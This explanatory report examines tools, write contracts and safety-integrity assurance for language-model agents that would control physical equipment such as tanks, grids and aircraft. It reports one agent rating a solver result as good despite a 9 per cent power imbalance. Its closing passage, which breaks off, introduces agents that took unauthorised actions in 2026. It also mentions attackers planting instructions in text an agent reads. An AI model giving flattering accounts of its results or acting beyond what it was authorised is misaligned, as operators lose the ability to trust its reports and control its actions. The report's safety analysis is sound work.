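# Control tools for language-model agents in safety-critical, changing environments: what to add and how to assure it

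## Agents, control systems and functional safety: the terms needed

A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again. It acts through tools, which are functions that other software runs at the model's request, such as a web search or a database query. Engineers now propose, and in a few places operate, tools that let an agent read and command physical equipment, including particle accelerators, process plants and power grids. A wrong command there can injure people, and the state of the equipment keeps changing while the model computes its next action.

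People who build and regulate such equipment disagree about how far to let an agent act. Some would bar language models from all control and safety decisions. Others would let an agent send commands once a person has approved them. A third group would let it act alone within limits that conventional equipment enforces. A fourth holds that the model matters less if the tools that pass on its commands are certified. Judging between these views requires terms from both language-model software and industrial control.

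Our example throughout is an invented tank that must not be more than 90 per cent full and is filling at 0.5 percentage points a second. The tank will reach that limit in a minute if it is 60 per cent full now, and in twenty seconds if it is 80 per cent full.

### The agent loop and one tool call

Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, break the loop into four steps. The agent observes the state of its environment, reasons about what to do, acts by issuing a command or using a tool, and updates its memory with the outcome. The cycle repeats until a stopping condition holds. They point out that, unlike a single chatbot answer, a loop can accumulate errors from one pass to the next and can include actions that are impossible to undo.

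In the acting step, the model itself touches nothing. A language model produces text, and other software decides what to do with that text. Suppose that an agent has two tools for the tank: a read tool, which reports the level, and a write tool, which changes the opening of the inlet valve. Developers commonly connect tools of this kind through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for describing tools to a model and calling them. One program, the server, offers the tools. The application that runs the model connects to the server through a component known as a client. A single call then goes like this:

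1. The client requests a list of tools. For each one the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which is a formal statement of the parameters that the tool accepts.
2. The application places these descriptions in the text that the model receives, along with the job and a record of what has happened so far.
3. The model emits structured text that names a tool and fills in its parameters: set the inlet valve to 20 per cent. The valve has not moved.
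4. The application reads this text and runs the call, asks a person first, or refuses.
5. If the call goes ahead, the client sends it to the server, which checks the parameters and runs the function. The function passes the command on to the equipment's own control system.
6. The server returns a result or an error, the application adds it to the model's text, and the model runs again.

The *Tool calls* documentation for AG-UI, a protocol that links agents to the applications people use, describes this division of labour as "the agent proposes, the application disposes". The write path is everything a command passes through between the model's request and the valve. Engineers can put a runtime filter on this path, a component outside the model that checks each proposed action and passes, alters or refuses it. They can specify what happens to the text the model emits in step 3 even if they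 can't predict that text.

MCP settles little of this. It requires servers to validate inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls. Model Context Protocol (2026), the revision of 28 July, still only recommends that a person be able to deny a tool call. An input can also be valid without being sensible. A valve opening of 100 per cent satisfies any ordinary schema, even when the tank level is at 89 per cent, unless the tool's developer has added a check on the level. When a check fails, the server returns an error with enough detail for the model to correct the request and try again. This works well for a date in the wrong format, but the tank level rises by five percentage points during a retry that takes ten seconds.

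### Control without AI

Industrial equipment has run under automatic control for generations, so an agent would join a system that already works. The computers and devices that monitor or run physical equipment are called operational technology. NIST, the US standards institute, describes the basic unit as a control loop in its guide to operational technology security. A sensor measures a physical property. A controller compares the measurement with a setpoint, the value it has to hold, and calculates a correction. An actuator, such as a valve, a breaker or a motor, carries out the correction. For the tank, the controller might have a setpoint of 70 per cent and close the inlet valve as the level approaches it. These loops repeat continuously, with cycle times from milliseconds to minutes. NIST notes that people may be unable to meet such timing requirements reliably, which is one reason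 to use automatic controllers.

Operators supervise the loop. They watch the process on screens, change setpoints, adjust the controller and can take over by hand. Loops can also be nested, so that one loop's measurement determines another's setpoint. An agent could therefore work at different levels. It could do an operator's job, such as choosing a new setpoint every hour while a conventional controller handles the fast adjustments, or it could do the controller's job and move the valve directly.

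Control keeps equipment within its operating limits, which are the permitted ranges of values and rates of change. HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, distinguishes three kinds of device for cases where control fails. An alarm alerts an operator to something that needs attention. A trip detects that the process has passed a set point related to its safe limits and automatically acts to bring the equipment back to safety. An interlock blocks control actions that could start a hazard, whether they come from an operator or the control system. On the tank, a trip might shut a second inlet valve. If that valve takes four seconds to close, the level can rise another two percentage points while it closes, so the trip has to act at 88 per cent or below.

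A trip like this carries out a safety function, which means that it brings equipment to a safe state when a dangerous condition arises and does so independently of the controller. If the two share a level sensor and it sticks at 60 per cent, below the controller's setpoint, the controller keeps filling the tank and the trip does not act. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the main standards in this area. The first edition of its process-industry standard, IEC 61511, requires designers to keep an ordinary control system separate enough that it cannot compromise the safety functions (IEC, 2003). If a device's failure would both upset control and require the trip to act, designers may share that device between the control system and the trip only after an analysis has shown that the overall risk is acceptable.

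Engineers often locate all this equipment on the Purdue model, which maps a plant's networks by level. The levels below follow LMU's *OT Security Notes* (2026), and the split between levels 4 and 5 follows Forescout, a security vendor.

- Level 0: the physical process, with its sensors and actuators.
- Level 1: the controllers.
- Level 2: the operators' screens and supervisory software.
- Level 3: site operations, including the historian, a database of past readings.
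- Level 4: the site's business network, with its file servers and telephones.
- Level 5: the corporate network, with email, personnel and customer systems.

A buffer zone usually separates level 3 from level 4, so nobody can connect directly from an office computer to a controller. Security agencies have since used the same levels to say where AI belongs.

### Reliability, safety and security

A tool is reliable if it does what its user asked. A system is safe if it harms nobody, and secure if nobody can subvert it. Al-Refai and colleagues treat reliability, safety and security as separate dimensions of trust in an agent. In the tank example, a write tool that always opens the valve to exactly the requested position is perfectly reliable. But if the agent uses it to keep the tank filling at 85 per cent, the level passes the limit ten seconds later, even though every component is working.

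A trip can also fail by acting when it isn't needed. One that shuts the inlet twice a week when the tank is only 40 per cent full is a nuisance and an expense, but it does not overfill the tank. Process engineers call this a safe failure, or a spurious trip. A reliability figure that counts safe and dangerous failures together is therefore a poor measure of safety.

Security concerns attackers, who can cause an overflow even when the tool is reliable and the plan is reasonable. They might falsify the level reading or plant an instruction in a maintenance log that the agent will read. Safety standards mostly do not cover such attacks. IEC 61508, the general standard from which the process-industry one derives, excludes precautions against unauthorised people from its scope, according to IEC's basic guide (2004). The third edition, now in preparation, will require analysts to consider security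 when they identify hazards but otherwise sets no requirements on malicious action, according to Genorma's catalogue entry, *IEC 61508-1 ED3*. A safety grade under IEC 61508 is therefore weak evidence about what an attacker could do.

### Demands and safety integrity levels

IEC's guide defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of injury or damage to health. Functional safety is the part that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs, such as a sensor that cuts power to a motor before the windings overheat. Insulation that withstands the heat may protect against the same hazard, but it is not functional safety because it does not respond to an input. In the tank example, the trip is part of functional safety, but a basin to catch the overflow is not.

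A specification for a safety function states what the function must do and how likely it must be to succeed. The guide gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When someone lifts the cover by 5 millimetres or more, the motor must lose power and the brake must stop the blade within one second. The required likelihood of success is specified as a safety integrity level (SIL), one of four grades, each with a maximum failure rate. The blade guard must meet SIL 2. The SIL applies to the whole chain from switch to brake, and when a safety function relies on a person's action, the chain includes that person.

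A demand is an occasion on which a safety function has to act. The tank's trip faces a demand when the level reaches the trip point, whether because the controller failed, an operator typed the wrong setpoint or an agent opened the valve too far. If a safety function faces no more than one demand a year, engineers measure failure by the probability that it fails when a demand comes. If demands come more often, or if the function works continuously, they use the rate of dangerous failures per hour. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* sets out the bands for both measures.

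| Level | Up to one demand a year: probability of failure on demand | More frequent or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The two measures answer to different situations. A trip that acts once in five years can break and stay broken unnoticed, and nothing happens until the next demand. The rate of accidents is then the rate of demands multiplied by the probability of failure on demand:

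accidents per year = demands per year × probability of failure on demand

Suppose the tank's owner will accept one overflow in 1,000 years and expects one demand every five years. The trip can then fail on at most 0.001 ÷ 0.2 = 0.005 of demands, which falls in the SIL 2 band. When demands are frequent, multiplying the demand rate by the failure probability no longer gives the accident rate, because the next demand comes almost as soon as the trip breaks. Accidents then happen about as often as the safety function fails, so the failure rate itself has to be low. The two columns roughly agree where they meet, at one demand a year. There, a failure probability of 0.01 gives 0.01 accidents a year, which over 8,760 hours is a little over 10⁻⁶ an hour.

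By the same formula, an agent could make a plant more dangerous without touching any safety function. If its mistakes raise the demands on the trip from one every five years to one a year, overflows become five times as frequent, even though the trip is as reliable as before. HSE likewise says that designers have to take failures of ordinary control systems into account where those failures can raise the demand rate.

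Ordinary control systems and human operators count for little in these calculations. For a control system not designed as a safety system, HSE accepts no claim of a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one failure in eleven years. For an operator who must respond correctly to a demand, it treats a failure probability of 0.1 as typical of a well-designed system and 0.01 as the best achievable with exceptional care. The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the next. What these standards require of AI is a separate and contested question.

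### Safe states and dynamic environments

A safe state is a condition in which the equipment can stay without harming anyone. With the inlet shut and the level below 90 per cent, the tank can be left unattended. HSE calls this kind of protection passive because it consists of isolating the plant or removing power. Other processes need active protection. A chemical reaction that generates its own heat may need emergency cooling or an injected chemical that slows it down, and the pumps and power supplies behind these measures then have to keep working.

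Some equipment cannot be stopped immediately without danger. An aircraft in flight, for example, is in a safe state only once it is on the ground, and a person or a system has to fly it there. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers move the control surfaces, so cutting power to the computers would create an emergency. Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?*, which reproduces IEC's own explanation, lists fly-by-wire among the safety functions that work continuously. A note to the definition of "safe state" in the 2003 process-industry standard says that some safe states exist only while the process is under continuous control. Designers of such systems provide spare controllers or a degraded mode in which the equipment keeps running with reduced capability. An emergency stop for the agent is still useful in these systems, provided that something else takes over the controls.

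Even where a safe state exists, the agent has to reach it in time. Most agents so far have worked on things like files. An agent editing a document can reason for ten minutes and find the document unchanged, unless another program has modified it. A dynamic environment is one whose state changes while the agent is reasoning, whether or not the agent acts. If the agent reads the tank's level as 75 per cent and takes twenty seconds to choose a command, the tank is 85 per cent full when the command arrives. The command may then be wrong even if the reading was accurate when taken and the agent reasoned correctly.

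Doing nothing also has different consequences here. In a file system, an agent that is unsure can stop and ask, and a runtime filter that refuses a doubtful action leaves the files as they were. The tank, however, keeps filling while the agent waits for an answer or after the filter refuses an action. A filter that wrongly blocks a command to close the inlet valve will cause an overflow unless the trip behind it works.

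## The tools an agent would need to run physical equipment

Proposals to let language models operate equipment grew out of earlier work on letting them use software. *Grid-Mind* (2026), which describes an agent for assessing new connections to a power grid, traces that work to ReAct and Toolformer, which showed that a model can learn to call outside functions, and to ToolLLM, which extended the idea to more than 16,000 functions. In 2023 chemists built Coscientist and ChemCrow, which could each look up reactions, plan a synthesis and send instructions to laboratory robots. In *Automatic Control With Human-Like Reasoning*, Andriuškevičius and Sun (2024) had an agent direct aircraft in a traffic simulator. Newer models have overtaken the ones in these systems, but the design of the tools remains useful. Since 2025 engineers have built several agents for power grids, and Al-Refai and colleagues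 also survey proposals for vehicles, robots, supercomputers and communication networks.

A chemical synthesis can often wait for the next instruction, but our tank keeps filling. An agent controlling the tank therefore needs some tools that a laboratory agent can do without.

### Finding and reading a signal

To read the tank's level, the agent needs to know the name the control system uses for it. Many particle accelerators run on EPICS, a control framework in which every quantity has its own name. Cosylab's *Bridging the Gap Between AI tools and Particle Accelerators* (2026) explains that a program subscribes to a quantity by name, and the computer hosting that quantity then sends the current value, followed by an update whenever the value changes by more than a set threshold. If the program subscribes to the wrong quantity's name, it receives valid readings of that quantity instead.

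A large plant has thousands of these names, so the agent needs a tool that can search them using an ordinary description. A search for "tank level" might find the measured level, the setpoint, the alarm threshold and the same three values for a neighboring tank. The tool should return all of them, each with a description, a location, a unit and whether the agent may change it. If it returned only the best match, the agent could fill one tank based on the other tank's level. No check on units or ranges would catch the mistake, because both readings are percentages.

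Each reading must include more than a number. Cosylab, which builds control systems for accelerators, lists a time stamp, the state of the connection, an alarm or quality flag, and the precision of the data type. The time stamp shows how old the reading is. If the connection has dropped, the reading is the last value to arrive. The quality flag identifies a sensor that still transmits but that the control system has marked as faulty. *Grid-Orch* (Liu, Dong and Lian, 2026), an agent for studying local distribution grids, also attaches a unit to every value so that the model cannot silently mistake one unit for another.

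A number can be wrong even when its source is fully recorded. *GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) describes an agent, unrelated to Grid-Mind, that takes every figure from a numerical solver rather than from the model's own reasoning. The design calls for a check that the power flows balance to within a tiny tolerance before the agent interprets a result. Yet in a sample session the agent reported a solved grid with 4,242 megawatts of load and only 3,868 of generation, a gap of nearly 9 per cent. The agent pointed out the gap and suggested that it might come from the way the software reports its totals, but still rated the solution's convergence as good. On live equipment, the read tool should mark such a result as suspect, so that detecting the problem does not depend on the model.

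### Checking before acting

Operators work from written procedures and from logbooks of past events, and an agent needs to search both. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 73 emergency tasks in simulated cockpits of two light aircraft, without the emergency checklists or a tool for looking them up. A review of all 557 failed runs by four of the models found that in 39.1 per cent, the model had acted on a stated reason that conflicts with the aircraft's handbook. One model, restoring power after an electrical fire, left the standby battery off on the mistaken grounds that the fire procedure required this.

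Using a stronger model helped less with errors that several models shared. These errors clustered in 20 tasks, where the best model succeeded in 40 per cent of runs. It succeeded in 80 per cent of runs on 20 comparison tasks that the weakest models had found just as hard. The reasons behind the shared errors were plausible as general knowledge about aircraft but wrong for the aircraft in question. A look-up tool ought to prevent this kind of mistake, although Yuan and colleagues did not test one.

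A searchable library of past cases can also help an agent. Andriuškevičius and Sun gave their agent a library of earlier conflicts between aircraft, with notes on which commands had worked. A single agent running the Llama 3 model resolved 91 of 120 conflicts with the library and 62 without it. The library appears to have drawn on the same 120 scenarios, so some of the gain may have come from looking up the answers. Agents also sometimes created a new conflict by copying an old solution that did not fit the situation, even though their instructions warned that the cases were similar and not identical. Andriuškevičius and Sun suggest repeating the warning at the end of every retrieved document.

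A simulation tool lets the agent try a command before sending it. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes GridDebugAgent, which repairs faults on a simulated network in this way. In one example, it disconnects a line, recalculates the power flows, finds the voltage too high at two points and lowers the generators' setpoints. For the tank, the tool would take a valve opening and return the predicted level over the next few minutes. It would have to start from the present level and finish quickly, because the real tank keeps filling while the simulation runs. The agent also has to use the tool often enough. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026), a benchmark for grid studies, gives agents a limited number of such checks and records whether they stop too early and whether they have evidence for their claims.

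The agent must also know what the equipment currently allows. Developers can write fixed limits into the agent's instructions, as Liu and colleagues do with standard voltage limits, but some limits change. If a maintenance crew has taken the tank's trip out of service, the instructions still describe a working trip. A limits tool should provide live information on the 90 per cent limit, the trip point, whether the trip is in service and which interlocks are blocking which commands.

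### Waiting, holding and handing over

A coding assistant has some form of most of these tools. It searches files, reads manuals, runs tests and makes edits. General-purpose agents usually lack tools for surroundings that change even when the agent does nothing.

One of these tools would let the agent sleep until something happens. The 2024 air-traffic agent had a monitoring tool that watched the traffic for a number of seconds and then reported any change, but the agent had to guess how long to watch. In one failed case it told an aircraft to change altitude by 4,000 feet, checked too soon and made a new plan that sent two aircraft climbing towards each other. A better tool would let the agent name the conditions that wake it, such as the tank's level passing 75 per cent, the sensor's quality flag changing or sixty seconds going by. EPICS already sends an update when a value changes, so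 developers would only need to add software that starts a new run of the model in response.

Undoing a command is harder on equipment than on files. GridDebugAgent can save and restore a snapshot of its network because the network is simulated. The tank's agent can put the valve back where it was, but the liquid stays in the tank. Similarly, when Yuan and colleagues score cockpit runs, a model that corrects an unsafe setting still fails.

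The agent can hold, which returns the tank to its conventional controller at the last approved setpoint, or stop, which shuts the inlet and leaves the tank in its safe state. Each should be a single call with no arguments, since the agent will need it when other things have gone wrong. Cosylab proposes a watchdog, a program that checks that an AI service is still responding. If engineers connected the watchdog to the hold tool, the tank would return to its controller even if the agent crashed.

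A person taking over from an agent needs more than an alert. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes a simulator in which air traffic controllers can take over a single aircraft from an AI agent and see the manoeuvres the agent had planned, if the agent supplies them. The tank's operator would need to know the level, the valve opening, any commands still in force and the time left before the level reaches 90 per cent. At 80 per cent, the operator would have only twenty seconds, which may be too little to understand the problem and act. None of the tools in GridMind (seven), the air-traffic agent (five) or the cockpit benchmark (twelve) puts equipment on hold or hands it to a person.

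### The contract for a write tool

A write tool can put very few limits on what an agent sends. The air-traffic agent's SendCommand tool, for example, passed a line of text to the simulator. The corresponding tool in the cockpit benchmark takes the name of a control and a value, and rejects values that do not exist. It still carries out valid settings that are unsafe, because Yuan and colleagues want to see whether the models avoid them. On real equipment, the tool should enforce a contract, meaning a set of rules on what it accepts, does and reports.

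A contract for the tank's inlet valve might look like the one below, assuming that the tank fills at 0.5 points a second when the valve is fully open, that the fill rate is proportional to the opening, that nothing flows out and that the valve needs at most four seconds to move.

| Term | Rule for the inlet valve |
|---|---|
| Request | Valve name, opening in per cent, duration in seconds, request number, time of issue |
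| Authority | The agent has control of the valve, and an operator can take it back at any time |
| Range | Opening from 0 to 60 per cent, for 10 to 30 seconds |
| Rate | The opening can rise by at most 20 points in 30 seconds and fall by any amount |
| Preconditions for any opening above zero | Level reading under two seconds old and of good quality; trip in service; predicted level no higher than 85 per cent |
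| Expiry | The tool discards a request more than five seconds old; the valve closes when the duration ends, unless a new request has arrived |
| Repeated call | A request number that the tool has already seen returns the first result and moves nothing |
| Read-back | Position from the valve's own sensor, five seconds after the command |
| Result | DONE, REFUSED or UNKNOWN, always with the latest measured position and level |

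The tool calculates the predicted level when it receives the request, from its own reading of the tank:

predicted level = current level + 0.005 × opening × (duration + 4)

The factor of 0.005 is the rise in level per second for each percentage point of opening, and the extra four seconds allow time for the valve to close. Suppose the valve is at 40 per cent and the agent requests 60 per cent for 30 seconds. If the tank is at 70 per cent, the predicted level is 80.2 per cent and the tool accepts the request. If the tank is at 78 per cent, the predicted level is 88.2 per cent, which is above the trip point, and the tool refuses. It would still accept an opening of 20 per cent for the same time, which would take the level to 81.4 per cent.

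Closing the valve is exempt from the rate limit and the preconditions, so that a faulty level reading cannot block it. The exempt action depends on the equipment, so for a valve that supplies emergency cooling, it would be opening.

Of the two expiry rules, the five-second limit stops a command from acting on a tank that has changed since the agent sent it, and the duration ensures that the valve closes if the agent fails after sending a command. A slow agent needs longer durations, or the valve will keep closing while it reasons, but the longer the duration, the lower the tank level must be for the tool to accept a request. With the valve 60 per cent open for two minutes, the level can rise by 37.2 points, so the tool could accept the request only with the tank below 47.8 per cent.

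Networks and software retry calls, so the same command may arrive twice. A command to open the valve by another 20 percentage points would then open it by 40, so the contract uses absolute positions. But if an agent requests 60 per cent, receives no reply and then requests zero, a delayed copy of the first request could still reopen the valve. The request number and expiry time prevent this. The application should assign both, since a model has no clock and may repeat a number.

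The read-back has to come from the valve's position sensor, so that a reply of DONE from the valve tool means the valve has moved. Reading back the commanded value shows only that the control system has stored it. In the logs of the 2024 air-traffic agent, the tool replied that an order to descend had executed successfully, although the aircraft would still need time to reach its new altitude.

Errors need equal care. In Grid-Orch, a failed call returns a hint, such as an instruction to load the circuit first, which the model can use to correct itself. For the tank, a refusal should give the predicted level, the limit and the valve's current position, still 40 per cent open. The third result, UNKNOWN, is for a connection that fails after the command has been sent, when the valve may or may not have moved. The agent would resend the command if it assumed failure, or stop monitoring if it assumed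 success. When it receives UNKNOWN, it should read the valve position before doing anything else.

The trip stays in place as a backup because the tool is ordinary software and may rely on the same level sensor as the controller. Cosylab advises facilities to check, before adopting autonomous agents, that repeated protective actions do not wear out the hardware, because training models often involves exploring conditions that operators would avoid.

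Yuan and colleagues recorded safety violations in 296 of 2,628 cockpit runs. With the right sensors, a write tool could enforce many of their safety rules through its contract, such as keeping the cabin vents shut until a fire is out. But 1,604 runs failed, and in two thirds of those the model achieved the critical outcomes but left other required steps undone. A contract would not fix these omissions, because it can only block wrong commands.

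### Suites for grids, air traffic and cockpits

Jin and colleagues' GridMind, which works on power grids, has three tools that find the cheapest way to run a grid, change the load at one point and report the network's status. Four more solve a starting case, simulate the loss of each line in turn, examine one loss in detail and report the results. All six language models they tried solved the standard test grid with 118 connection points. Asked which line failures matter most, five models gave the same list, with a worst overload of 137 per cent. The sixth listed one different line and reported a worst overload of 165 per cent. The solver did the arithmetic each time, but the language model chose what to report. Jin and colleagues had no reference answer, so the sixth model may have been wrong or may have found a worse case that the others missed.

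Later tool suites are larger. Grid-Orch has 36 tools, nine of which change simulated equipment such as capacitors and voltage regulators. In demonstrations, it produced the same numbers as hand-written scripts and took under two minutes to do work that had taken hours. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes 34 tools for the simulator used at RTE, the French transmission operator. One of these tools exports the study as a standalone script that an auditor can run without the agent.

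Air traffic control has no comparable library of tools. Andriuškevičius and Sun's five tools list the aircraft, report conflicts, monitor the traffic, send commands and search past cases. Their best set-up resolved 119 of 120 conflicts in the open-source BlueSky simulator. The agent in *Towards Naturalistic Human-Machine Teaming with LLM Agents* (Xue, Verma and colleagues, 2026) writes BlueSky commands as text from the simulator's documentation, and it translated 71 per cent of spoken-style instructions correctly. The researchers also trained a small language model to steer around other aircraft. In that test it was no safer than a plain neural network with about 12,000 parameters, succeeding in 94.8 per cent of episodes against the network's 96.1 per cent.

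Without such training, results can be poor. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (2026) reports that, in simulations of small drones, an untuned model had high rates of near-collision and that training on human-labelled decisions gave the best overall results. A model's radio calls can also sound right when its decisions are wrong. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) compared nine models with a human controller and found that this happened often.

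The cockpit benchmark has four tools for listing controls, reading them, setting them and ending the run. Eight more look up weather, airport notices, aircraft performance and regulations. An imagined human pilot does the continuous flying.

| Suite | Tools | Acts on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, grid | 7 | Simulator | All six models solved the 118-point grid; five of six agreed on the worst line failures |
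| Liu and colleagues, grid | 36 | Simulator | Same numbers as direct scripting |
| Picault and Goubet, grid | 34 | Simulator | Completed a multi-step study of failures; no success rates yet |
| Andriuškevičius and Sun, air traffic | 5 | Simulator | 119 of 120 conflicts resolved |
| Xue and colleagues, air traffic | Text commands | Simulator | 71 per cent of instructions translated correctly |
| Yuan and colleagues, cockpit | 12 | Simulator | Best model succeeded in 72.6 per cent of runs, and in all three runs of 53.4 per cent of tasks |

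These percentages cannot be used to rank the sectors because the studies define success differently. Jin and colleagues count a success when the solver returns a correct solution, while Yuan and colleagues require the agent to meet every goal without a safety violation at any point in the run. Only the aircraft in BlueSky keep moving between commands; the grid and the cockpit do not change until the agent acts. Cosylab's design is for real accelerators and makes every signal read-only unless a facility opens it for writing, but its validation is still only planned. The company says read-only assistants for operators, in which it includes Osprey, are already useful, but it considers agents that act on the machine much riskier.

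### Why more tools can make an agent worse

A longer list of tools gives the model more to read and more chances to choose the wrong one. If each tool's description takes 200 tokens (word fragments), 36 tools take up 7,200. The Llama 3 model in the 2024 air-traffic study could process only 8,000 at a time. Current models can process far more text at once, so the harder problem now is telling similar tools apart. GridMind has two tools that load and solve a starting case, but each belongs to a different agent, so neither agent has to choose between them.

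Picault and Goubet argue that too many low-level functions make tool selection difficult, and that overly general tools are hard to control. SendCommand has the second problem. It is easy to select because it is a single tool, but engineers cannot attach a separate contract to each command sent through it. Picault and Goubet propose building tools around an engineer's tasks instead of the simulator's individual functions. They do not measure how accuracy changes with the number of tools.

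The nearest evidence on shorter tool lists comes from systems that divide the work. When Andriuškevičius and Sun split their Llama 3 agent into a planner, an executor and a verifier, each with only some of the tools, it resolved 115 conflicts instead of 62. Xue and colleagues' system retrieves the documentation most relevant to a request, then selects the command in one step and fills in its values in another. Splitting the job this way raised accuracy from 43 to 71 per cent. Both changes also gave the model extra passes at the problem, so the gains cannot be credited to shorter tool lists alone.

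Access can also depend on the user's role. Picault and Goubet would keep tools that change the network's structure away from people who only operate it. Their server also shortens what the tools return by dropping limit violations that do not affect the outcome, summarising the rest and supplying details page by page on request. Such a filter needs care on live equipment, because one that reported only tanks above 90 per cent would leave out a tank at 87 per cent and rising.

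Liu and colleagues go further and package three common jobs as "skills", programs that call the tools in a fixed order. The model only chooses which skill to run. This addresses the omitted steps that were so common in the cockpit, although the model can still choose the wrong skill.

Shortening the list of tools can leave the agent without one it needs. Yuan and colleagues gave every task the same twelve tools because a tailored set would have revealed what the emergency was. On real equipment, whoever tailors the set has to guess the emergency in advance and may guess wrong. Every set should therefore include tools for holding, stopping and handing over.

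## The case for keeping language models out of control and safety decisions

The surest way to stop an agent from sending a dangerous command is to give it no write tool. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) comes close to recommending this. It says that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the guidance on 3 December 2025 with the NSA, the FBI and the national cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

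The guidance is voluntary, but it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to add AI. Owners should first ask whether an established technology would do the job. In its summary, NSA (2025) advises adding AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks. Our tank already has a controller that holds the level at 70 per cent and a trip that shuts the inlet. A language model would have to add enough benefit beyond these two to justify the new ways it can fail.

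### Why the agencies object

The sentence about safety decisions is based mainly on concerns about reliability. A language model can make up a plausible but false answer, and because developers usually build some randomness into its output, the same readings can produce different answers. If an operator asks whether the tank's trip is in service, a model might say yes because trips usually are, and the operator couldn't tell from the answer that it was a guess.

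Models also drift, becoming less accurate as the plant departs from the data they learned from. If the owner fits a larger pump, the tank might fill at 0.8 percentage points a second. A model trained on the old pump would still predict that a tank at 60 per cent will take a minute to reach its limit, but it will actually take about 37 seconds. A language model that reads the plant's manual has the same problem if nobody has updated the manual.

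Engineers can usually trace a conventional controller's mistake to a setting or a line of logic, but they often cannot do this with a language model. This makes the model's errors harder to correct and its decisions harder to audit. Researchers are developing tools to explain what models do, but CISA and its partners say it is an open question whether these would be adequate for industrial equipment. They add that AI may be too slow for the strict timing of some control loops, and that this matters more when the AI takes an active part in control.

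Connecting a model to a plant also gives attackers a new way to reach the plant. They can corrupt the data the model learns from, or insert instructions into text it will read.

The remaining objections concern the people in the control room. An AI system that raises false alarms distracts them, and even a low error rate can produce many false alarms when real faults are rare. A model that checks the tank's level sensor once an hour makes 8,760 checks a year. If the sensor is faulty in five of those checks and the model raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of the rest, the operator receives about 88 false alarms and at most five real ones. An operator who has learned to ignore the model's alarms may ignore a real fault.

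Operators who rely on a model that is nearly always right may overlook whatever it misses, and they may lose the skill to run the equipment by hand when the model fails. Better models should fabricate less, but they could make this loss of skill worse, because operators would have fewer chances to practise and less reason to check.

### Where AI sits on the Purdue levels

The agencies distinguish language models from predictive models, which learn from past readings to forecast a value or classify a condition. Engineers typically use predictive models at levels 0 to 3, close to the equipment, and language models at levels 4 and 5, the business networks.

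| Purdue level | Predictive models | Language models and agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0: sensors and actuators | Supply of data for training | No example given |
| 1: controllers | Spotting local anomalies, balancing loads, maintaining a known safe state | No example given |
| 2: operators' screens and supervision | Early signs of equipment faults, with an alert to operators | No example given |
| 3: site operations | Forecasts of maintenance needs | Possibly advice to operators; the type of AI is left open |
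| 4 and 5: business networks | Analysis of plant data together with business data | Improving business processes, possibly using data exported from the plant |

These are examples of established and potential uses, so an empty cell does not mean a use is banned. The entry for level 1 is surprising, since maintaining a safe state is close to what a safety function does. CISA and its partners do not explain why a predictive model may help there but a language model should not. A plausible reason is that a small model with a few numerical inputs and a fixed set of outputs is much easier to test than one that reads and writes free text.

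### The tools that remain

The agencies prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out and the AI system has no standing access to the plant's network. For the tank, the historian would send readings through a one-way link to a copy outside that network, and the model would read the copy. An operator or engineer would receive the model's advice and handle it through the site's existing procedure for approving changes.

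Under this arrangement, an agent would keep most of the read tools it needs. It could still search for signals, look up procedures and past cases, and simulate a command. The write tool and the calls that put the equipment on hold or stop it would belong to the operator instead.

The copied data always lags behind the plant. If the historian exports readings once a minute, the tank level can rise by 30 points between exports, so a model may be advising on a reading of 60 per cent when the tank has already reached its limit. The design suits slower work, such as the agencies' own worked example of an industrial generator whose owner wants 30 days' warning of a failure. The main risk they list in that example is that someone replaces a part too early.

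Exporting data creates its own security risk. Network diagrams and control logic stay useful to attackers for years, and a central store of readings can help them plan a more precise attack. A one-way link prevents an intruder who has taken over the model from commanding the valve, but not from stealing the data or falsifying the advice.

### What the wording permits

The agencies define "safety", when used alone, as functional safety. A "safety decision" is therefore a decision about protective mechanisms, such as where to set the tank's trip or whether to take the trip out of service for maintenance. Choosing the controller's setpoint is not a safety decision in this sense.

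The wording on control is much weaker. The agencies ask operators to "limit" active control by AI without a person in the loop, because of safety concerns and delay. They urge caution with AI that directly influences control, since a problem can escalate before anyone notices. They even discuss AI that rewrites a plant's control logic, and recommend safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors and points at which a person can intervene. They also want every process that uses AI to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual operation. Much of this advice would be unnecessary if they expected AI to have no role in control.

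Excluding language models from control as well would go further than the agencies do. The best argument for it is that an agent's poor setpoints can place more demands on the trip, so control decisions affect safety indirectly. A human operator's poor setpoints can do the same, and engineers handle that by estimating the demand rate and building a trip to match. The argument for exclusion is therefore strongest when nobody can credibly put an upper limit on how often the agent will err.

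### Agents that exceeded their scope in 2026

Most of the agencies' objections concern models that get things wrong. In 2026, AI companies reported a different problem, in which agents pursued their tasks competently but took actions nobody had authorised.

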